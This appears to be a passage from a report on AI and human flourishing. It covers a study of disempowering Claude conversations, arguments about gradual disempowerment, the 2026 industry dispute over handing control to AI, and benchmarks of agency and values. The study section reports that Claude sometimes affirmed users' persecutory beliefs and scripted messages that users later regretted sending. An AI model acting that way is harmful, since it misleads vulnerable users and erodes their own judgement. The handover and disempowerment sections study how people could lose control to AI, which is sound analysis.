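| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe belief cases. Most of the risk is in conversations on personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. The rates were also higher among users who were more vulnerable or depended more on Claude.

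Claude seldom had to push users, who asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and mostly accepted the reply. In some of the severe belief cases, Claude affirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In some of the action cases, it scripted whole courtships, including how many hours to wait before answering a message.

More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the model could still have misjudged how often rare cases occur. If every belief conversation it rated moderate or severe was really moderate, overrating about one in six of them would have produced the same severe rate. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates. The study could also have missed a lot because it assessed each conversation separately, so it might not detect a user who hands over one small decision a day for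 a year.

### Thumbs up, then regret

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions.

Ratings fell below average when a user had apparently acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some people who had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The low ratings are partly built into the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases. But users who had apparently acted on a false belief still rated the conversation above average, so ratings were a useful warning only when people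 had noticed that something was wrong.

In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs that users had taken actions they regretted. The researchers found no such cases for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell Claude.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People talked to Claude more about risky topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. The researchers can't say why. Two new Claude models came out at about that time. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or, as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, people may have sent in fewer complaints about them, so personal conversations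 made up a larger share of the rated conversations.

Choosing replies by what people prefer did not much change the share of disempowering replies in a test by Sharma and colleagues. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad replies, generated 32 replies to each and let a preference model, a system that scores replies by how well they match what people prefer, choose among them. The raw ratings had suggested that training an AI to earn thumbs up would make the problem worse, so this result is better than expected, although the prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy. Still, the preference model was trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it gave autonomy no real protection.

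All of this concerns one company's users, and assistants with other personalities may attract different people. The definition also leaves out much of what autonomy means, because it covers what happens to a person in a given situation but not their options or abilities. By this definition, a clear-headed prisoner is empowered, and someone who has let an assistant make every decision for ten years has lost nothing if they happen to agree with all of them. Researchers have begun to test how far assistants support people's agency more broadly, but they can't tell from a transcript alone whether a user could still manage without an assistant.

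### Why approval is weak evidence

The usual indicators of autonomy are consent, choice and satisfaction. A hospital keeps signed consent forms, a pension fund offers its members several investments, and an app asks its users for a rating. These are reasonable evidence that people are running their own lives, as long as their judgement doesn't depend on whoever wants their approval.

Suppose 40% of a city's residents would support a plan after thinking it over by themselves. The city's AI assistant recommends the plan, and some residents simply vote as it advises:

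| Residents who follow the assistant | Vote in favour |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A quarter | 55% |
| Half | 70% |
| Nine in ten | 94% |

Support is highest when hardly anyone is judging the plan, because the loss of independent judgement itself raises the vote. This differs from the Boston case, where the housing scores improved while the community disappeared, but the loss of community did not cause the improvement.

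The assistant may well be right about the plan, but the residents' votes add nothing to its recommendation if they only repeat its opinion. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out how much independence can matter. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the majority will also be right 90% of the time. Copying therefore makes the group less reliable even though it makes each person more reliable. Real voters share many of their mistakes, so they would do worse than 98%, and a superhuman adviser might do better than 90%. People would then have good reason to follow the adviser, but their vote would no longer be a check on it.

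Following advice isn't always a loss of autonomy either. Sharma and colleagues accept that people often defer to others for good reasons. A woman who lets an AI manage her pension because she would rather spend her evenings painting has made a decision about her own life. Her neighbour may do the same because he no longer trusts himself with money. Both tick the same box every year, but they may differ in whether they would notice bad advice and could take the decision back. Neither has any reason to take it back while the advice is good.

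Counting how often people reject an AI's suggestions wouldn't show whether they still judge for themselves, because rejections fall both when the advice improves and when people stop checking it. A tester could instead slip in advice that conflicts with a person's values and see whether they object. This would work for simple cases, such as recommending a steakhouse to a vegetarian. On harder questions, the tester could find out what the person values only by asking, and by then the person's answer may have come from the assistant.

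### Preferences that adapt

People's wishes can also change to suit their circumstances without anyone advising them. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences. Like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, people stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing the change. Elster contrasted this with deliberately teaching oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. He argued that if a lack of options has shaped what people want, it is hard to see why satisfying those wants should settle what is just.

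The father in Marienthal who gave up his concerts and newspaper and said he could get along may have stopped wanting what he could no longer have. An outsider could at least see what was missing from his life, but a loss of autonomy is harder to see because it can leave everything else in place. Suppose an AI allocates a city's flats, school places and jobs. In the first year, 40% of residents say they would prefer to choose for themselves, and ten years later only 10% do. The AI may have chosen well and won people over, or they may have stopped wanting a choice they couldn't have, or forgotten what they used to get out of making one. The approval rate is 90% in each case, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

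One way to find out is to offer the choice again. People who stopped wanting to choose only because they couldn't will probably find that they do want to. The city could let a random group of residents make their own choices for a year, then ask whether they want to continue. But choosing takes practice. People who haven't looked for a flat in ten years might do it badly, hate it and ask to have the AI back, and they would be right that it does the job better. The trial would then favour the AI even if the residents had lost something they once valued. The city would learn more by asking people before the AI takes over and keeping a comparison group who never stop choosing.

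Officials can easily abuse the idea of adaptive preferences, because it lets them dismiss any answer they don't like. A council that overruled its residents because it judged their contentment inauthentic would not be defending their autonomy. It seems safer to use the idea as a reason to keep options open than to ignore what people say.

### When institutions no longer need people

People can lose control of their society even if they still make their own everyday choices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI seizing power. They give two reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well today. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think everyone underestimates how much this need for workers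 keeps institutions serving people, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

They give the example of a customer who can buy a cup of coffee because she has money, which she has mainly because somebody needs her work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that money will by default go elsewhere. Strikes will lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. Firms that insist on human oversight will fall behind firms that don't, and people will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which will make the AI harder to do without. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies enriched by automation could use their money to influence the state and public opinion first.

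In the milder version of this future, people remain rich, through investments or payments from the state, while the economy increasingly serves purposes they didn't choose. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might appear to thrive by the traditional measures. A council that judged each step only by income, health and growth would have no reason to object. People's influence over institutions would be a by-product of their labour, like the friendships in the workshop, so no plan to replace that labour would list the loss of influence among its effects.

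*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that technology keeps progressing without interruption while humans slowly lose power. If AI progress stalled while important work still required people, people would keep much of their leverage. This is a fair point about the argument's structure, but it would be rash to count on a stall after a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

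A more basic objection is that being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Plantation owners needed slaves, while rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners whose work they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote and have working relatives, but that only shows that power can rest on something besides labour. States that live on oil are the closest existing test, and the results are mixed. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it had been one for decades, and it still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and police. Established institutions can probably outlast the need for most people's labour for a while, but no country shows what happens when the state doesn't need human staff either.

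AI could also strengthen people's position. If everyone had a loyal and very capable adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough, since a company's AI would serve the company just as loyally. Much would depend on whose advisers were better, and on whether people wanted to hear the warning. The Claude ratings are a little discouraging on this point.

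### The dispute over "handover"

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control without anyone deciding that they should. In late 2026, the AI industry began to argue openly about whether people should give up control on purpose. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had quietly accepted that machines would take over running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people believed this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good. He urged his listeners to reject this view.

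Some people think it would be good to hand decisions to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander on what he would do if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they hoped for: "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." Teslo opposes this, and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also describes a developer at a large AI company who expected such an outcome but didn't want it, and thought it much better than everyone dying.

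On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once it is statistically safer.

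Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

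Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's view that a society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He compared this to old arguments about autocracy, which might decide faster but still isn't worth having. In his view, the report conflated letting AI govern with letting it finish a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his own earlier remarks, though Mills's quotations seem mostly compatible with Amodei's distinction.

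Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. Their core belief, they wrote, is that AI should "maximize human empowerment and ensure that people remain in control". They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each new threshold of capability. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

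Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from plainer statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers Mills's framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier statements. But he doubts that any of the companies has an alternative to handover, and sums up the industry's position as "The Plan is No Plan". He says that every approach he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, either hands control to AI, would fail, or is worse.

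### Control in name

By December 2026 nearly every company leader in the dispute had publicly promised to keep people in control, and autonomy had louder defenders than any of the other five goods, so a reviewer would be unlikely to forget it altogether. But the dispute produced very little that a reviewer could check. OpenAI's statement does point to one measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may be a useful indicator of how capable a model is, but it can't show who is in control, because a city could use the same model to look up information or to make the mayor's decisions.

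Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a job is clearer, and most people would probably accept it, but it is hard to apply to a city. Drawing up a bus timetable, a hospital rota or a draft budget is a job. A city could give AI several hundred such jobs, each with good reason, and leave the council to approve the results by checking indicators. The council would still govern in law, but nearly everything that affects residents would follow from work its members couldn't assess. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a future in which people "just have no idea what is happening anymore", even if no AI has formally replaced a government.

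Institutions can keep a power in name long after losing it in practice. The British monarch still has to approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Anyone who measured royal power by the share of laws with royal approval would find it complete. The monarch lost this power without anyone abolishing the approval, though few people regret the loss because voters gained from it. Defenders of human control could likewise win a rule that a person must sign every important decision and still end up with control in name only. Stafford Hospital had an official definition of dignity and survey questions about it, but neither did much for the patients.

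A council's legal right to stop a plan can be worth having even if it is never used, because the council would need it if the plan began to do visible harm. But the right is useful only if the city can manage without the plan. After twenty years, the staff who knew how to run the buses and hospitals may have retired. The council may not discover this until it tries to stop the plan, so the loss could go unnoticed for as long as the plan goes well.

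Defenders of autonomy could ask for a test that a city can fail. For example, the council might have to run one department without AI for a month each year, making its own decisions and accepting the results. Services would get worse that month, and some residents would reasonably complain. If the department couldn't cope and the council had to call off the exercise, it would at least know how much control it had left.

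## What current AI evaluations check

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, measure how capable or dangerous an AI model is. A few recent ones concern goods close to the six. Reviewers could in principle add these scores to their list beside income and health, but all of these benchmarks test how a model behaves, and reviewers need to know how a plan would affect people.

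### Scoring advice for its effect on flourishing

The broadest of these tests is the Flourishing AI Benchmark from Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) lists its dimensions as character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Of the six goods, only relationships and meaning have their own dimensions, which leaves out community, dignity, craft and autonomy. The paper also treats job losses as out of scope.

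About seven in ten of the original 1,229 questions have a fixed right answer, and most of these come from existing exams. A model earns points for meaning by answering academic philosophy questions, and for relationships by answering sociology questions and a practice exam for family therapists. The other questions are open-ended, such as how to allocate retirement savings. An AI judge playing an expert answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the user could act on it, and adds up the points. Harmful or useless replies get zero. Judges for other dimensions also score any reply they find relevant, so advice on savings that mentions talking to the family can earn points for relationships.

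The judges may be rewarding tone more than substance. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23% of the factual health questions right, about what you would get by guessing among four options. Its open answers on health scored 88, compared with 92 for OpenAI's o3, which got 78% of the factual questions right.

Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so that high scores in some dimensions can't fully make up for a low score in another. In practice this has little effect unless a score is close to zero. The best model in 2025, o3, scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else. Its overall score was 72, compared with 73 under an ordinary average. If no dimension covers a good, doing badly on that good doesn't lower the overall score.

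Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) has newer results, with the leading models at 83 or 84 overall. It also gives scores under Christian criteria, which Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, apply to the same set of questions. These are the averages across models:

| Dimension | July 2025, 28 models | June 2026, 36 models | June 2026, Christian criteria |
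|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 81 | 84 | 72 |
| Relationships | 67 | 84 | 75 |
| Happiness | 65 | 82 | 66 |
| Health | 72 | 81 | 75 |
| Faith | 35 | 80 | 50 |
| Meaning | 56 | 74 | 59 |
| Character | 58 | 70 | 61 |

The rise since 2025 is hard to interpret because Gloo cut the question set to 807 and rebalanced it during that time. By December 2025, the Faith score had already risen 44 points in five months to reach 79, probably more because the questions changed than because the models did. Scores can also change when the questions stay the same. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions with fixed answers fell from 83% in December to 37% in June. Gloo used the same judge models throughout but says it can't control hidden changes to them.

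The last column shows how much the results depend on whose idea of a good life the judges apply. Skytland and colleagues criticise models for "Procedural Secularism", by which they mean avoiding religious commitments, relying on therapeutic language and putting individual autonomy first. Someone who cares most about autonomy might count putting it first as a merit. So Rittel and Webber's point about cities, that a plural society has no undisputed public good, also applies to benchmarks.

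### Testing support for human agency

Autonomy has a benchmark of its own. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting. They look for six behaviours in an AI assistant:

- asking for missing information
- leaving the user's values alone
- correcting false beliefs
- leaving major life decisions to the user
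- encouraging learning
- declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser

In one evaluation, AI models wrote 3,000 test messages from imaginary users, and an AI judge scored the replies of 25 assistants. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a student wanted help understanding a result in statistics without being told the answer. An assistant that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment kept all ten points, while one that explained the result got none.

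Support for agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on the whole but worst at leaving users' values alone, which a single score would have hidden. The test for this involves users with odd priorities. For example, a user who cares a great deal about palindromes has to choose between a palindrome and money, and the assistant loses points for steering them towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose eccentric values partly to avoid setting off the models' safety filters. A low score may therefore reflect a tendency to dismiss eccentric values more than a tendency to change anyone's religion or politics.

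Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some of the criteria are debatable. Experienced users may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion and would see a refusal as a limit on their agency. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the result as a score to maximize.

Of these benchmarks, the learning test comes closest to checking for craft, but it checks only whether the reply contains the elements of good teaching. Shen and Tamkin's trial measured what people had learned by giving 52 volunteer programmers a quiz. A benchmark can cover 25 models because it doesn't need human participants.

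### What agents do when values conflict

A model may also act on different values from the ones it expresses. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as agents, using software that lets a model carry out a task in many steps, for example by looking up and changing records. They built 4,335 tasks in simulated settings. In each task two values conflict, but the agent isn't told this. An AI judge scores how closely the agent's actions fit each value. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring guides.

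On one inventory of life values, the average scores were 7.5 for family loyalty, 4.3 for independence and 3.6 for privacy. On another, self-direction scored 6.8, one of the highest results. An evaluator could therefore conclude that agents value autonomy or that they don't, depending on the inventory used. The scores also describe only what the agent favoured in a simulation, in which no real family could benefit from its loyalty.

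Dong and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. The score for a given value varied by more than one point in 74% of comparisons and by more than two in 26%. They compare this with gaps of 0.33 to 1.25 between models, but those gaps are between averages over many values, which vary less than single scores. On privacy alone, the models ranged from 2.3 to 4.9, so the comparison doesn't show that the software matters more than the model. It is safer to conclude that a test result applies to a model in a particular setup. An operator can also change the values on purpose. The researchers added instructions to the agent's software that got GPT-5.4 to rank five moral values in exactly the order they had chosen.

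### Measures of AI ethics

These three benchmarks are recent. For years, researchers concentrated on fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 computing papers, collected through February 2024, and found that about 90% concern these four principles. The rest cover seven others, including dignity, solidarity, and freedom and autonomy.

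Part of this imbalance may be due to cost, since researchers can compute most fairness measures from a model or its outputs, whereas every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy in the review involves users. Consumers are unlikely to correct the imbalance. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in four countries to choose between AI systems with different ethical features. People cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, which researchers already measure, and gave solidarity low priority. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference except for responsibility.

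Rismani and colleagues also worked out what each measure shows about harm. For example, the share of a model's replies that contain offensive language indicates a hazard, but it doesn't show whether anyone was hurt. They found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one part of a system, such as a model or a dataset, to harm that users later experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result. The measures of harm to society as a whole all concerned information or the environment rather than culture, the economy or politics, so they would not cover the loss of a community.

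According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, there is no standardized data for tracking progress on even the popular principles of fairness, privacy and explainability.

### Coverage of the six goods

The table combines the benchmarks and the review with the studies of AI companions, lost skills and Claude's conversations from earlier sections.

| Good | A model's words or actions | A user's experience | Effects on people over time |
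|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Whether recommendations give users shared cultural content (Rismani and colleagues) | None | None |
| Dignity | None | Questionnaires on feeling treated as less than human (Rismani and colleagues) | None |
| Close relationships | Relationship advice (Hilliard and colleagues); refusing to act as a partner (Sturgeon and colleagues); family loyalty in simulations (Dong and colleagues) | Loneliness and attachment to a chatbot (Fang and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues) | Trials of up to four weeks (the same two studies) |
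| Craft | Encouraging learning (Sturgeon and colleagues) | None | Skill without AI over months or years (Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues); a quiz after one session (Shen and Tamkin) |
| Meaning | Philosophy questions and life advice (Hilliard and colleagues) | None | None |
| Autonomy | Six supportive behaviours (Sturgeon and colleagues); independence in simulations (Dong and colleagues) | Perceived control (Rismani and colleagues); regret in real conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | None |

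The first column is the fullest because it is the easiest to fill, but reviewers most need the last one. The two can differ widely for close relationships. Models now average 84 on relationships in Gloo's benchmark, but Kirk and colleagues found no detectable social benefit from a month of chatbot use. Someone may get excellent advice from a chatbot about seeing friends more often and still stay in every evening to talk to it.

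Developers also name some of these goods in their own documents. In October 2026 OpenAI listed human agency and care among the five values in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Outsiders need a test to check such a commitment. The nearest public test for agency is HumanAgencyBench, but it came out a year earlier and uses its own definition. Agent-ValueBench includes a value called care, but it comes from a moral psychology questionnaire and may not mean what OpenAI means by it.

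### Good answers and bad plans

Suppose a model scores 100 on every benchmark in the table. It gives warm advice about loneliness, encourages its users to learn and leaves them to make their own decisions. If a city asks it for a plan to raise incomes and improve housing, its scores won't show whether the plan would break up a neighbourhood, because none of the tests involved one.

A model that is considerate in conversation might also be considerate when it plans, so the scores may be some evidence about the planner's character. However, Dong and colleagues found that the same model can rank values differently when it answers multiple-choice questions than when it acts. Planning a city differs even more from answering one person's message. The city would also have told the planner to raise certain indicators, and that instruction could outweigh any consideration the model shows by default.

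A more relevant test would give models planning tasks in which the obvious solution destroys something the instructions don't mention. Models have probably read about the West End, so researchers could disguise it and other past cases, then check whether a model protects the residents' ties or at least warns that the plan would cut them. A model that failed would be a poor choice of planner, but passing would show only that a model can spot losses people have already learned to recognise, in plans people can follow.

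### Adding flourishing to the indicators

One response to these gaps is to build better metrics. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) want societies to judge AI by whether people's lives improve. They propose indicators for six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. These cover several of the six goods in this report reasonably well, though autonomy and craft are not listed separately. The relational indicators include loneliness, trust, volunteering, practical support and whether people feel treated with dignity, and the spiritual indicators include meaning and purpose.

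The central measure is the Return on Flourishing, which is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent. Ratios of this kind favour small, cheap improvements. If one plan raises flourishing by 2 points for £1 million and another raises it by 10 points for £10 million, the first has twice the return and does a fifth of the good. But Ruan and colleagues don't rely on the ratio alone. They would approve an AI project only if it also meets these conditions:

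1. No dimension falls below a minimum agreed in advance.
2. No affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
3. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
4. No feasible alternative would do better.

Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs over twelve months, one unit at a time, so that units still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, security, meaning and contact with colleagues. They would send the project back for redesign, even though it would count as a success in an ordinary business review.

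This would be a real improvement on what most companies do, and in the coal mines it might have saved managers years of trouble. The minimums are especially useful, but a good that isn't on the list has no minimum. The example adds autonomy and opportunities to learn to the workers' survey, which shows that the list can grow once somebody thinks of a missing good. But opportunities to learn are not the same as skill, since a company could offer plenty of courses while its staff forgot how to work without AI.

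Some of the proposed indicators are also weak proxies. A lower divorce rate may mean that marriages are happier or that fewer people can afford to leave. Counting participation in community groups would have missed the West End's peer groups, which had no formal membership. Ruan and colleagues would combine such figures with surveys, but they consider surveys too slow and costly for fast-moving companies and look to administrative data for quicker signals. But in Boston and Stafford, asking people directly gave good warning, while the administrative records looked fine or officials explained them away.

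The framework's creators say nobody has yet tried it in the field. They warn against using the Return on Flourishing as a ready-made goal for AI, but they also propose building flourishing into what AI systems maximize and giving it more weight as production becomes abundant. A capable system could then exploit any flaw in the indicators. Even without that proposal, the framework mostly depends on measuring people after a change has begun, so it suits trials better than approving a plan nobody has lived under.

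### Values that scoring distorts

In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that some goods suffer from being scored at all, and describes three distortions. The first is categorical, because a common scale treats a treasured friend as replaceable by enough of a useful service, though the two are different kinds of thing. The second is relational, because an act gets its meaning from the people and customs around it. A camera can record an eyelid closing, but only someone who knows the people can tell a wink from a twitch. The third is temporal. A gift repaid on the spot becomes a purchase, so a system that rewarded prompt repayment would destroy the custom it was meant to encourage.

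She also uses the political scientist James Scott's account of German scientific forestry. In the eighteenth century, foresters began planting timber trees in regular rows and clearing away the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. But the undergrowth had sheltered animals and fed the soil, and after several generations the forests began to die. The foresters had measured timber well enough, but they mistakenly removed everything that didn't count as timber, including things the trees needed to grow.

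The forest is a good example of a harmful target, but it doesn't show that measurement itself does damage. A forester who had counted birds and tested the soil might have noticed the problem decades earlier. Schmer-Galunder makes a stronger claim, citing the physicist Norman Campbell's view that true measurement needs quantities that add up, as lengths do, which would rule out measuring love and justice. This standard is too strict. Temperatures don't add up either, since combining two cups of water at 20 degrees doesn't make water at 40 degrees, but thermometers are still useful. Similarly, asking people how many neighbours they could call at night can show that friendship is disappearing, even if their answers don't capture what friendship is.

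Her argument is more convincing about goals. She points out that people want the right amount of some things, such as courage, rather than as much as possible. A planner told to maximize contact between neighbours might force it on people who want to be left alone. HumanAgencyBench and Agent-ValueBench also say that their scores should not become targets. But reviewers who picked the draft with the highest community score would make that score a target, so they would do better to set a modest minimum and choose on other grounds.

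In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) suggests that evaluators should at least stop reducing values to one number. She compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers in different countries, which shows whose values the model resembles without judging any of them correct. A council could also report the spread of answers to its own surveys. An average of 6 out of 10 for belonging might describe a town where nearly everyone feels moderately at home, or one where most people feel very much at home and a minority feel like strangers.

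Refusing to score a good is also a problem, because a review that uses only indicators then gives it no weight. Schmer-Galunder would give affected communities the authority to interpret their own values and would protect some things from optimization altogether. Residents could, for example, declare a market or a festival off limits. That might work for things they can name, but another part of the plan can still draw customers away from a protected market, and residents can't foresee this if nobody can follow the plan.

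### Letting AI do the interviews

Schmer-Galunder prefers what anthropologists call thick description, an account that explains what people's actions mean to them. It usually takes one to three years of living in a place, which she admits is impractical for AI. A more practical approach is to have an AI system interview people at length. Anthropic used Claude to interview people for studies in 2025 and 2026.

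Interviews appeal to reviewers because an interviewer can follow up. Someone who rates their neighbourhood 7 out of 10 may explain, when asked, that they would rate it 2 if the woman downstairs moved away. Open questions can also bring up goods that nobody had listed, which no benchmark or fixed survey can do. A city could afford to interview every willing resident, including those who speak a minority language or work nights.

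Interviews still capture only what people say. Herbert Gans lived in the West End for months and could see habits that residents took for granted and might never have mentioned. Patients with dementia can't sit through an interview, and frightened patients may not trust it. Interviews are also a problem if the company whose system wrote the plan runs them, or if residents already rely on the same assistant for their opinions.

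A council can't read 50,000 transcripts, so AI would have to summarise them, and the summary could easily turn into a table of percentages. The council would then again be approving plans by indicators, with an AI choosing the categories. Councillors could reduce this risk by reading a random hundred transcripts in full and ringing some of the people back, which would take a few days and wouldn't require them to understand the plan.

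Before a plan starts, a good interviewer would learn more about what residents would hate to lose than the single question in Boston revealed. Reviewers could give those answers to the planner or use them to decide what to watch during a trial. But the interviewer can warn of a loss only if it understands the plan, and then the council is relying on the interviewer's judgement as well as the planner's.
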